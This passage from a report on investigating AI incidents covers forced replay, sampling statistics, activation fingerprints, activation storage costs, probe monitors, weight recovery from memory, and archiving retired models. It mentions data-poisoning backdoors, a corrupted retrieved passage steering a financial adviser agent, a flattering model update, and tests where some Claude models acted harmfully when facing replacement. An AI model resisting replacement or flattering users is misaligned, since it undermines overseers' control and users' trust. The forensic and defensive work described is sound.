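An investigator can avoid the randomness of sampling by giving the model the saved context window followed by the answer it produced, all as one input. At each position, the model computes the probabilities it would have used to choose the next token but doesn't choose one, and the investigator reads off the probability of the recorded token. The same pass recomputes the activations. This forced replay has three to five times the throughput of generation, according to Karvonen and colleagues, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

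In the case of the adviser, forced replay could show where the answer turned towards the fraudulent product and how strongly the model favoured it at that point. If the product's name had a probability of 90% with the suspicious passage in the context window and 1% without it, that would be good evidence that the passage influenced the answer. The investigator should look at the first token that commits the answer to the product, because once the recorded answer contains "I recommend the high-yield", the rest of the name may be probable even without the passage.

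The recomputed probabilities are approximate. The original server produced the answer one token at a time, while forced replay processes it all at once, so the kernels may add numbers in a different order and round differently. Qin and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using vLLM in its normal mode, and found that 53 of 384 sets of scores matched exactly. Rounding can explain a drop in probability from 51% to 49%, but a drop from 90% to 1% is far too large.

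Forced replay also can't prove that the model wrote the text. Someone could type a harmful answer by hand, and the model would still assign probabilities to it. Very low probabilities would raise suspicion, but a careful forger could choose plausible words.

Many fresh runs answer a different question: how often does the model behave this way in this situation? The investigator uses the saved context window and the original temperature with a new seed each time, and counts how often the adviser recommends the product. If the behaviour occurs with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

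1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent run, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs. With p = 0.001, that is 2,995 runs. For small p, the number is about 3/p, so a 1-in-10,000 behaviour needs about 30,000 runs.

A few clean runs are therefore poor evidence that the model was not at fault. Thinking Machines Lab's "New York City" answers made up 0.8% of the total, so someone who tried the prompt 100 times would have had about a 45% chance of missing them. Even 3,000 clean runs only make fault rates above about 1 in 1,000 unlikely. At that rate, if the adviser has answered 100,000 similar questions, it has made about 100 bad recommendations.

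Measuring a behaviour's rate also takes many more runs than seeing it once. An investigator who observes it three times in 3,000 runs can say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is between about 0.2 and 2.9 per thousand. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take nearly 100,000 runs. Comparing the rate with and without the suspicious passage is more practical if the passage has a large effect, since a change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5 takes few runs to detect.

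Replaying a single answer many times is usually affordable. If each run has an 8,000-token context, 3,000 runs process 24 million input tokens. At the few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues give for generation, this would cost under about $100, and caching the repeated context could reduce the cost.

The methods require different levels of access. The firm or a regulator can do fresh runs through the provider's ordinary interface as long as the provider still serves the model, but they can't control which server group handles the requests. Forced replay generally requires the weights, and so does exact regeneration if the investigator wants to control the hardware and serving software. For a closed model, the provider has to do this work itself or give someone else access.

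### Checking a replay against the original

Forced replay is more useful if the provider saved a fingerprint of the original computation, which is a short summary of its activations that an investigator can compare with the replay. Without one, the investigator can see that the preserved model could plausibly have produced the answer, but a slightly different model might plausibly have produced it too.

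One method, TOPLOC, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final hidden layer. In its standard form, the record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, prompt or number format without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues argue, however, that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model on computers run by untrusted contributors and used TOPLOC to check their work up to 100 times faster than they had produced it.

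Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the thousands of activations at a token by a fixed random matrix to reduce them to a handful of numbers. The checker does the same during the replay and measures the distance between the two results. Such random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large distance means the original activations differed from the replayed ones.

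The table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect a subtle change, in which a server rounds its cached keys and values to 8 bits. Each method was tested on 32 tokens at a time and had to reach a detection score of at least 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of honest samples.

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
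| Llama 3.1 8B, same GPU type for original and replay | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 for the original and H200 for the replay | 7.25 | 32 |

The last row is a good reason to keep some of the original hardware, or at least access to it. When the GPU types differ, harmless rounding differences hide small faults, so both methods need much more data to find them. Even so, a million answers of 500 tokens each take up only about 155 MB at 0.31 bytes per token, or 16 GB at 32 bytes per token.

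Activation fingerprints have the same weakness as forced replay. They can show that a given model produces certain activations when it processes a given text, but a dishonest provider could write the text itself, run it through the correct model and save a matching fingerprint.

A second method from Karvonen and colleagues, Token-DiFR, also checks the choice of tokens and needs no storage beyond the tokens and the seed. The checker runs a forced replay, regenerates the random numbers from the seed, and works out which token the software should have picked at each position. If the recorded token differs, the checker measures how far its total, ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ, falls below the expected token's total. A tiny gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests a different model, different settings or an altered transcript.

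In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider had followed the agreed settings. Token-DiFR could detect a model with weights rounded to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with a detection score above 0.999. Detecting the 8-bit cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With mixed hardware, the method's standard score could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A single answer from the adviser may therefore be long enough to reveal a badly degraded model but too short to reveal a subtle fault. To detect a subtle fault, the provider would have to pool many answers from the same server.

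Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a fault similar to Anthropic's token-selection bug. In their simulation, the software ignored the model's scores 1% of the time and picked at random from the top few tokens. Token-DiFR readily detected this fault on Llama 3.1 8B. The conference version of *DiFR* says the method allows "retroactive verification of any logged inference request", which is close to what forensics needs. But the provider must have logged the seed and be able to reproduce its sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving where a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

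### Replaying an agent

An agent's output depends on its environment as well as the model. By the time anyone investigates, a website may have changed, a tool may return different data, and another agent in the conversation may be running on a newer model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that looks up order histories but falls back on generic advice when the lookup service limits its requests. A replay would not reproduce this fault if the service wasn't limiting requests at the time.

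Small differences also accumulate. If an agent has a 95% chance of repeating each step closely enough to stay on the same path, it has less than an 8% chance of staying on that path for 50 steps. Saved tool results help only until the replayed agent makes a call that the original did not, because the record contains no result for that call.

An investigator can replay the incident one step at a time. Each time the agent ran the model, the context window contained the web pages, tool results and messages it had received so far. With that window, the investigator can do a forced replay of the step without revisiting the websites. They can also run the step that called the transaction tool 3,000 times from the same starting point to estimate how often the adviser would have made that call. The final transcript is a less reliable substitute for the context window because it may not match what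 the model received at each step.

Questions about what would have happened next are harder to answer. For example, would the adviser have searched again and found the same product elsewhere if it had not seen the corrupted passage? To find out, the investigator has to let the agent continue in a copy of its environment, with simulated tools for anything the record doesn't cover. The results are only as reliable as the simulation. The transaction tool must always be simulated, because the replay could otherwise move a client's money a second time.

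## Logging activations or recomputing them later

Since forced replay recomputes a model's activations, there may be little reason to have saved the originals.

Investigators can check activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one thing, such as signs of an attempted cyberattack. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. An attribution graph traces how these features influenced each other and the output for one prompt. In the financial adviser case, these methods might show whether the model represented the product as fraudulent while recommending it. To confirm that a feature mattered, the investigator would have to change it and see whether the output changes. This requires the weights, and anyone who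 has the weights and the input can usually recompute the activations too.

### What storage and recomputation cost

Most of these methods read the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and updates. Saving one vector per layer takes

bytes per token = layers × width × bytes per value

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At two bytes per value, its activations take up about 4.1 MB per token, or 4.1 petabytes (PB, a million gigabytes) per billion tokens. The token numbers for the same billion tokens take up 4 GB at four bytes each. A million answers from the adviser, at 8,500 tokens each, would produce about 35 PB of activations. The formula leaves out the keys, values and other intermediate results inside each layer, so a complete record would be larger.

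Recomputation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, around 40% of its rated peak. For a billion tokens, that gives

(2 × 405 × 10⁹ × 10⁹) / (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 million seconds ≈ 560 GPU-hours

Attention to earlier tokens adds roughly 2 × layers × width × n operations per token, averaged over a context of n tokens. For this model, that adds about 4% at 8,000 tokens and 65% at 128,000.

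IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated in October 2026) lists H100s at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, with Amazon's cloud service, AWS, at $5.97. CloudZero lists AWS's standard storage at $0.021 to $0.023 per GB per month, depending on volume. It lists AWS's cheapest archive, which can take up to 12 hours to return a file, at $0.00099 per GB per month. The table uses the AWS prices and adds DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model from 2026.

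| Per billion tokens | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size of activations | 4.1 PB | 3.5 PB |
| Standard storage, per month | $87,000 | $74,000 |
| Archive storage, per month | $4,100 | $3,500 |
| Recomputing everything once | 560 GPU-hours, $3,400 | 68 GPU-hours, $400 |
| Standard storage of the token numbers, per month | About 10 cents | About 10 cents |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's activations take much less compute to recompute than Llama's because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). But its activations are not much smaller than Llama's. With 61 layers and a width of 7,168, the formula would give 0.87 PB, but the model's residual stream carries four vectors side by side, so the real figure is about 3.5 PB.

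Even in the cheapest archive, a month of storage costs more than recomputing everything once. Newer chips probably don't change this much. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the B200 at $10.58 an hour, before a price update due in October 2026, but the B200 is considerably faster than the H100. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median price across providers in November 2026 at $5.45 for the newest GPUs and $1.60 for the group that includes the H100, so many investigators could pay less than the table assumes.

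The assumed speed may be optimistic. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) tested a smaller model from the same family, with 13 billion active parameters, on four older AMD accelerators. Together they processed about 7,000 to 10,400 input tokens per second on inputs of 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a billion tokens would take 110 to 160 accelerator-hours, compared with the formula's estimate of 18 GPU-hours. Some of the gap comes from slower chips, but a real replay could easily take several times the estimated GPU time.

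This matters little for a typical investigation, because examining one bad answer doesn't require recomputing a billion tokens. Recomputing the adviser's 8,500 tokens on Llama 3.1 405B would take about 17 seconds of H100 time, or about 3 cents. Getting the model running costs far more. Its weights take up about 750 GB, according to *Reimagining Memory Access for LLM Inference* (2025), and an H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so the investigator would probably rent two eight-GPU servers, which together cost about $96 an hour.

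The default should therefore be to keep the tokens and the weights, and recompute activations when somebody needs them.

### Why some researchers store activations anyway

Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) seems to contradict this. It estimates that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, even though they take up a lot of space. The project trained sparse autoencoders on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and stored the activations on hard drives in 32-bit precision. Activations for eight billion tokens took about 100 TiB for one point in one layer of the 9B model, and about 17 PiB for every layer and measurement point in both models.

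At the AWS prices above, however, recomputing would be cheaper. Storing 100 TiB for ten days would cost about $800, while running eight billion tokens through the 9B model would take about 100 GPU-hours, or $600. The paper's estimate presumably reflects Google's internal costs, and the paper says the exact numbers depend on the infrastructure.

The more important difference is how often somebody reads the data. Suppose storage costs s per month, one full recomputation costs c, and researchers would otherwise recompute everything r times a month. Storage is cheaper when

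r > s / c

To justify storing the activations from all the layers of Llama 3.1 405B, r has to exceed about 26 in standard storage or 1.2 in the archive. Storing only one late layer costs about $750 a month, and one full read every four or five months is enough to justify that. Gemma Scope trained several autoencoders on each layer with different settings, and its team wanted to be able to retrain them at will, whereas forensic investigators might read the activations for only one answer in a million, and only once.

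In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) recommend storing activations on disk when training a probe on one layer. Their training runs used each stored vector 1,000 times. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained probes on all of a model's layers at once, and they recommend regenerating the activations during training. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers, since storage grows with each layer saved, while a single pass through the model produces the activations for every layer.

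Researchers with slower disks may regenerate activations even for a single layer. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, where one layer's activation vector takes 8 KB per token and the token itself takes only 2 bytes. It generated activations as needed because disk speed would have become the main bottleneck. As a compromise, researchers can store a limited sample of activations and reuse it, which reduced storage at least eightfold in every configuration that *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) tested. None of these projects had to keep activations for years in case someone asked about them.

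### When saved tokens and weights are not enough

To save memory, training software already discards many activations on the forward pass and recomputes them when it calculates how to adjust the weights. *State-Aware Activation Recomputation with Replay Contracts and Selective Preservation* (2026) concludes that this is valid only if the software restores the right versions of the stored values and the same randomness together. A forensic replay has similar requirements but takes place months later, often on different machines.

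If the weights are gone, stored activations would still be useful, but much less so than the weights. An investigator could apply an existing probe to the activations, since a probe is only a small set of numbers, but could not remove a suspicious passage and run the model again, or change a feature to test whether it mattered. A provider should make sure it has kept the weights before paying to store petabytes of activations.

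The provider can't accurately recompute activations if the log is missing part of the input. It needs to save the token IDs, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way, and a model sometimes generates a division that the tokenizer would not choose. It also needs the hidden system message and any images or audio in the form that reached the model. If a privacy agreement required the provider to delete the tokens, recomputation is impossible. Keeping the activations instead would be a poor way around such an agreement, since they can reveal much of the same text.

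Replaying the logged tokens through the same model won't reproduce the original activations if something else affected the computation. For example, a provider might use a steering vector, which is a direction added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A replay without that vector would produce different activations, so the configuration record should include the vector and its strength. A key-value cache doesn't cause this problem if the logged tokens produced it, because the same tokens can produce it again.

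Activations would be harder to recompute accurately for a model that reasons partly in vectors, without writing tokens. In forced replay, the recorded tokens keep bringing the computation back to the original path, so a small rounding error usually stays small. With no tokens to correct it, an error in an early vector would carry over into all the later ones. For such a model, saving the intermediate vectors might be worth the extra storage.

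**A small numerical difference can change the finding.** Suppose a monitor blocks a transaction when a probe's score exceeds 0.5. If the recomputed score is 0.49, the original might have been 0.51, so the investigator can't tell from the replay whether the monitor blocked the transaction. DeepSeek-V4's deterministic kernels are designed to give bit-for-bit identical results, which would help if the provider used them during the incident. Saving the original score is simpler.

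Expert routing can cause a larger difference. A provider could record which experts processed each token and force the same choices when recomputing the activations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picks six of 384 experts in each layer, so at two bytes per choice the record would take about 700 bytes per token, or 0.02% of the size of the full activations. For a mixture-of-experts model whose routing depends on other customers' requests, this is probably the most useful addition to the log for its size.

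### Cheaper partial records

Several providers already read activations while serving customers, in order to catch misuse. The cheapest thing to save is the result.

A linear probe on every layer needs about 2 × layers × width operations per token, which Cunningham and colleagues calculate as roughly 377,000 for a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token. In Anthropic's production design, a probe scores all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. When the company tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries.

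*Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's original safeguards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and that the company estimates roughly 1% for the newer design. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the new system had 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead. Google has also deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed comparably to a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports smaller savings for a combined system, which typically matched stronger language-model monitors at a half to a third of the cost.

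Reading the activations adds little delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested capturing one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found no measurable slowdown with one request at a time and a 0.067% slowdown with eight at once. The capture used 4 to 41 MiB of memory. These measurements don't include running a probe or writing anything to disk.

Anthropic's probe smooths its score with a moving average, so the software carries only one number from each token to the next. Saving that number would take four bytes per token, the same as saving the token itself. The saved scores would also be evidence about the provider's conduct. A regulator would want to know if the adviser's monitor gave the unauthorised transaction a high score and the system let it through. An investigator can't establish what the provider's system registered at the time by computing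 a score afterwards.

But a saved score measures only what the probe was trained to detect. The Anthropic probe looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the Google one looks for cyberattacks, so neither would be much use in investigating a fraudulent investment product. The probes in the Google study also examined only the input, so they would not have examined a bad transaction, which is an output. If the tokens and weights were saved, the investigator can train a new probe after the incident and run it on the old conversations.

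Investigators can answer a wider range of questions with sparse features, which also compress well. If a layer of Gemma 2 9B activates 50 features for a token, and each takes six bytes for its number and strength, the record is 300 bytes, compared with about 7 KB for the full vector at 16-bit precision. For each layer, finding the active features in a dictionary of 131,000 adds about 5% to the computation needed to run the model. Doing this for all 42 layers would take more than twice as much computation as running the model, so it makes more sense to compute the features on replay. Autoencoders also lose information. Gemma Scope notes that they miss some features that larger ones capture, and that researchers have no agreed measure of their quality.

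A provider could also save full activations for only part of its traffic. The table gives the cost of several partial records for Llama 3.1 405B, again at standard AWS storage prices.

| Record | Size per billion tokens | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score per token | 4 GB | About 10 cents |
| Full activations for a random 0.1% of tokens | 4.1 TB | $95 |
| One layer for every token | 33 TB | $750 |
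| Fifty sparse features in each layer | 38 TB | $870 |
| Full activations for a flagged 5.5% of tokens | 230 TB | $5,000 |
| Full activations for every token | 4.1 PB | $87,000 |

A random sample of saved activations will almost certainly miss any particular incident, but like an activation fingerprint, it lets the provider check its replays. If the recomputed activations differ much from the saved ones, something is missing from the record, and the provider can fix the record before an incident happens.

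Flagged traffic is more likely to contain the incident, provided the monitor was designed to detect that kind of problem. Saving only the exchanges that the system refused would take very little storage, but most harmful answers are in the exchanges it allowed. The volume of flagged traffic is also hard to predict. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced a rate of 18.7% on AgentDojo, a test of how agents handle malicious instructions. Keeping full activations for a short period, with an option to extend it when somebody reports harm, would limit the effects of such errors.

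For agents with very long transcripts, saving part of the key-value cache could speed up replay. DeepSeek stores compressed keys and values on disk. It has three strategies for the uncompressed ones, which cover only recent tokens but take up about eight times as much space: store them all, store them at intervals, or recompute them. With the compressed entries saved, recomputing the others means rerunning at most the last 7,808 tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro (a window of 128 tokens times 61 layers). An investigator with the same files could start a replay near the disputed step of a million-token transcript. But the provider would have to keep the files much longer than it does for serving, and they would work only with the original version of the weights.

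### Recovering weights that nobody saved

Recomputation also fails if a model's weights change while it is in use and nobody keeps the version that caused the harm. Some models keep learning after release. Oygenblik and colleagues cite Apple's Face ID, which retrains on new pictures of its user. They built AiP, which recovered 30 models from memory images, for cases where the only copy of the relevant weights is in a running device.

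The evidence in a model can change within minutes. In one experiment, researchers trained two image classifiers continuously and saved the contents of memory every five minutes. Partway through, they added poisoned pictures to the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model misread any picture containing a certain pattern. In MobileNetV2, the smaller classifier, the attack's success rate rose from under 1% to about 98% between one snapshot and the next, and was still about 97% after training on clean data had resumed. A daily checkpoint would have preserved the backdoor but could not have shown which five minutes of training introduced it.

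AiP searches the list of objects that Python keeps to manage memory, looking for one with the structure of a neural network. It reads the name and shape of each layer from that object. It then searches main memory for the matching blocks of weights and follows the addresses it finds there into GPU memory, where the weights themselves have no labels. It copies the weights into an empty model of the same design on the investigator's computer. In all 30 cases, the rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy as the original.

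Recovery took between 74 seconds and about 6 hours. It was generally much faster for PyTorch models than for TensorFlow models, because PyTorch links a model more directly to its weights.

Having the weights made a big difference when the researchers investigated a simulated self-driving car whose traffic-sign classifier an attacker had slowly poisoned. A black-box test, which used only the classifier's answers to submitted pictures, took 41 to 58 hours per model and missed the backdoor every time. A white-box test on the recovered weights took about an hour and a half and found the backdoor in every poisoned model, although it also raised four false alarms. This comparison covers only one pair of testing methods on small models, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

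AiP needs a complete image of main and GPU memory, and hardware that isolates a model from the computer's operator can prevent anyone from taking that image. The largest model tested had 94.6 million parameters and ran on a single GPU, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 4,300 times as many parameters. Oygenblik and colleagues argue that recovery time doesn't grow in proportion to model size, and their results support this for the sizes they tested. If a commercial language model were spread across many GPUs, investigators would also have to capture the memory of all of them at nearly the same moment.

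The closest thing to a successor is the phone study by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, which recovers conversations and their key-value caches. That helps when the inputs are missing, but not when a large model's weights have changed. Providers of large models can avoid depending on memory forensics by saving a checkpoint whenever they change the weights.

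## Keeping retired models in a form that still runs

A saved checkpoint is useful to an investigator only if somebody can still run it. Providers withdraw most models within about two years of release, sometimes within weeks, and it's often unclear what becomes of them afterwards. Four separate things can happen to a model:

- Deprecation is the announcement that a provider will withdraw a model, usually on a stated date. Customers can keep using it until then.
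- Retirement, which OpenAI calls shutdown, is the point at which ordinary requests stop reaching the model. The provider may still hold the weights and may even keep running them internally.
- Deletion removes the weights themselves. If no other copy exists, nobody can replay an incident on that model again.
- A model can also become unrunnable. The weights are intact, but the provider has lost the code, the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) or the hardware they need.

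Providers publish deprecation and retirement dates but say little about deletion. Google, for example, describes retired models on its cloud service as "permanently deactivated". Customers can tell that they have lost access, but not whether Google still has the weights.

### How long models stay in service

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Its preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*. On its cloud service, Google sets a retirement date once the next stable version is out and blocks new access to the old version a month before that date. A regulator that had never used the old version could therefore lose the chance to test it while the firm under investigation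 still had access.

The table shows some recent cases. The dates for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.7 Flash come from Google's change log for its developer API. Those for Gemini 4 Argon come partly from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the log.

| Model | Release or snapshot date | Notice | End of ordinary access | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | 6 months | January 5, 2026 | 22 months |
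| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | 3 months | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 6 months | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 61 days | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 61 days | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 18, 2025 | 11 days | March 9, 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | 14 days | December 15, 2026 | 9 weeks |
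| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | None in the change log | October 8, 2026 | 8 weeks |

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, half of what it promises in its policy for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance concerns require it, but OpenAI's list includes no reason in this case. That exception is a concern for investigators because a model that has just caused harm is a likely candidate for early withdrawal.

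Even normal lifetimes can be too short. Suppose the financial adviser's model entered service in January with a 14-month life, and a client complained in December. If the regulator opened a case the following April, the model would already be gone.

Once a model is retired, Anthropic's API returns an error for requests to it, while Google's developer API forwards requests for some withdrawn models to a newer one. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash since October 8. Forwarding keeps customers' software from breaking, but it could badly mislead an investigation. A regulator who re-ran the adviser's prompt under the old name might clear the old model after testing only the new one.

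A model retired from one product may still be available in another. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said developers could still use the retired models through the API. Google's enterprise service still supported Gemini 3.7 Flash on November 16, more than a month after the developer API had stopped serving it, according to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Amazon also sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock. An investigator should check these other routes quickly, but the serving software may differ. During Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, Bedrock customers saw far fewer misrouted requests than Anthropic's own customers did.

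A provider can remove settings while a model is still in service. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings from the October 21, 2026 version of its API. A request to that version with the adviser's recorded temperature of 0.2 would fail. Earlier API versions still accept the setting for models older than Claude 4.7, so an investigator would have to know which version to use. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, and any firm that kept its system prompt there needed to copy it out first.

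### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

Anthropic made the clearest public promise about retired weights in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025). It promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models "deployed for significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gives four reasons for preserving model weights. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value particular models, researchers want to study old models and compare them with new ones, and models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic doesn't list accident investigation, although investigators would need the same files as researchers. People who reject the more speculative reasons may still support the policy. For example, Mowshowitz's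 *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who dismissed the talk of model welfare as science fiction but was entirely in favour of archiving weights.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the transcript and its analysis of how the model was used. That analysis could help an investigator reconstruct a deployment. The model's answers are much weaker evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges, they depend heavily on context.

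Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant API access liberally. It also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays because the model's interview answers included a request for an outlet.

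Anthropic has kept Opus 3 running after retiring it. It chose Opus 3 for its character and its popularity with users and researchers, and made no promise to do the same for other models. By the end of November 2026 it had retired seven more models, and it says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

Anthropic's commitment may not preserve every model an investigator needs. It is unclear whether the commitment covers short-lived updates. If Anthropic rolled back a Claude update soon after release, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update, it might keep only the replacement's weights and not those of the withdrawn version. The commitment also excludes research models with little internal use, although these can cause harm too. One was involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

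Anthropic doesn't mention customers' fine-tuned versions either. OpenAI shuts down its customers' fine-tuned models together with their base models, and even a customer who has kept the training data may be unable to recreate one. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and from January 6, 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs.

Keeping only the weights may also not be enough. Both drops in Claude's quality, in 2025 and 2026, came from serving software or settings. Archived weights could have helped investigators rule out the model as the cause, but would not have been enough to reproduce the faults.

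Anthropic's promise to preserve its models gives outsiders no right to use them and no way to check that the files exist. The promise lasts only as long as the company does, so the weights could disappear in a bankruptcy. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could commit to having someone else take over the weights if it closes.

Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that he had seen no comparable step at other AI companies. OpenAI's deprecation policy covers notice and replacement models but not what happens to the weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted in 2025 that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on "a special hard drive" for historians, as LatestLY reported. His post was a farewell to one model and doesn't commit OpenAI to a general policy. A developer, Lify, has asked the company to publish one in the OpenAI forum thread *Developer api/concern gpt-4*. Google's lifecycle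 documentation doesn't cover what happens to the weights either. Models with downloadable weights are safer in this respect because anyone with a copy can keep it, whatever the developer decides.

### What it costs

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. At the AWS prices used earlier for activations, one copy costs about $23 a month in standard storage or $1 a month in the cheapest archive. *Model weight preservation*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, reports that three chatbots each estimated the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights at less than $100 a year. These are guesses, but simple arithmetic gives a similar answer.

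Keeping the model ready for users costs far more. A 1 TB model needs two eight-GPU servers, as Llama 3.1 405B does, at about $96 an hour. The provider pays for both servers even when no one sends a request.

| What the provider keeps | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| One copy in archive storage | $12 |
| One copy in standard storage | $280 |
| Three archive copies, plus four two-hour test runs | $800 |
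| One copy loaded and ready on 16 rented H100s | $840,000 |

The last figure would fall to about $210,000 at the lowest H100 rental price quoted earlier. A provider that owns its chips may pay even less, but it couldn't use those chips for newer models. A popular model also needs many more than two servers. Anthropic says it has to retire old models because the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

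Mowshowitz divides the cost of keeping retired models available into two parts. Engineers have to keep each old model compatible with systems that keep changing. The provider must also either leave a copy running or start one for each request, which is slow and expensive. He doesn't know how large either cost is, but he expects both to fall if users accept slower and less reliable access. Ordinary customers might not accept that, but investigators would, because a day's delay hardly matters to a case that takes months.

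Storage is cheap enough to archive the versions that Anthropic's promise may not cover. If a provider deployed 100 different sets of weights in a year, archiving one copy of each would cost about $1,200 a year. Training checkpoints are larger if they include the optimizer state needed to resume training. Fine-tuned versions can take up less space. One common method leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. An adapter with a billion parameters takes up 1 GB at one byte per parameter, but it is useless without the exact base model it was trained on.

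### An archive that somebody can start on request

A provider can therefore keep a retired model switched off but ready to start when an investigator needs it. OpenAI's deprecation policy comes close to this, since developers may in some cases be able to rent dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic's API access to Opus 3 on request is another partial example. In both cases the provider decides who can use the model, and neither company offers access to the weights, which forced replay usually requires.

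The archive has to contain everything between the saved context window and the recorded output:

- the weights, in the number format that the provider used in service;
- the tokenizer and the template that arranges messages and tool definitions into one sequence;
- the code for the architecture, and each build of the serving software that handled customers' requests;
- the hidden system messages, filters and any steering vectors, with the dates on which each was in force;
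- a set of test prompts with the token probabilities that the original system produced.

*Model weight preservation* uses the phrase in its title as shorthand for keeping the architecture and inference code too. This is sensible, but a provider should spell it out, because different teams may look after the weights and the serving software. It is safer to archive each build on the day it enters service than to wait until retirement, when the provider may already have overwritten some builds. The provider should file each build under the same hash that the request records use, so that an investigator could fetch the software matching the record of the unauthorised transaction.

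Providers usually package serving software in a container, a file that bundles a program with the libraries it needs. A container protects against changes to those libraries, but it still relies on the host computer's operating system and chip driver. Providers should record the versions of both and keep copies where possible. Some containers also download files when they start. Those files may have changed or disappeared years later, so the archived version should start without an internet connection.

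Hardware is the hardest part to preserve. Software compiled for one generation of chips may not run on the next, and a provider that rents Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips depends on the cloud company to keep old machines in service. Providers that own their chips could keep a few old servers for replay. If the old hardware is unavailable, engineers would have to adapt the model to newer hardware and measure how much its output probabilities change. An adapted model is probably good enough to show that a retrieved passage strongly influenced an answer, but it is poorly suited to finding subtle faults because rounding differences between chips can hide them.

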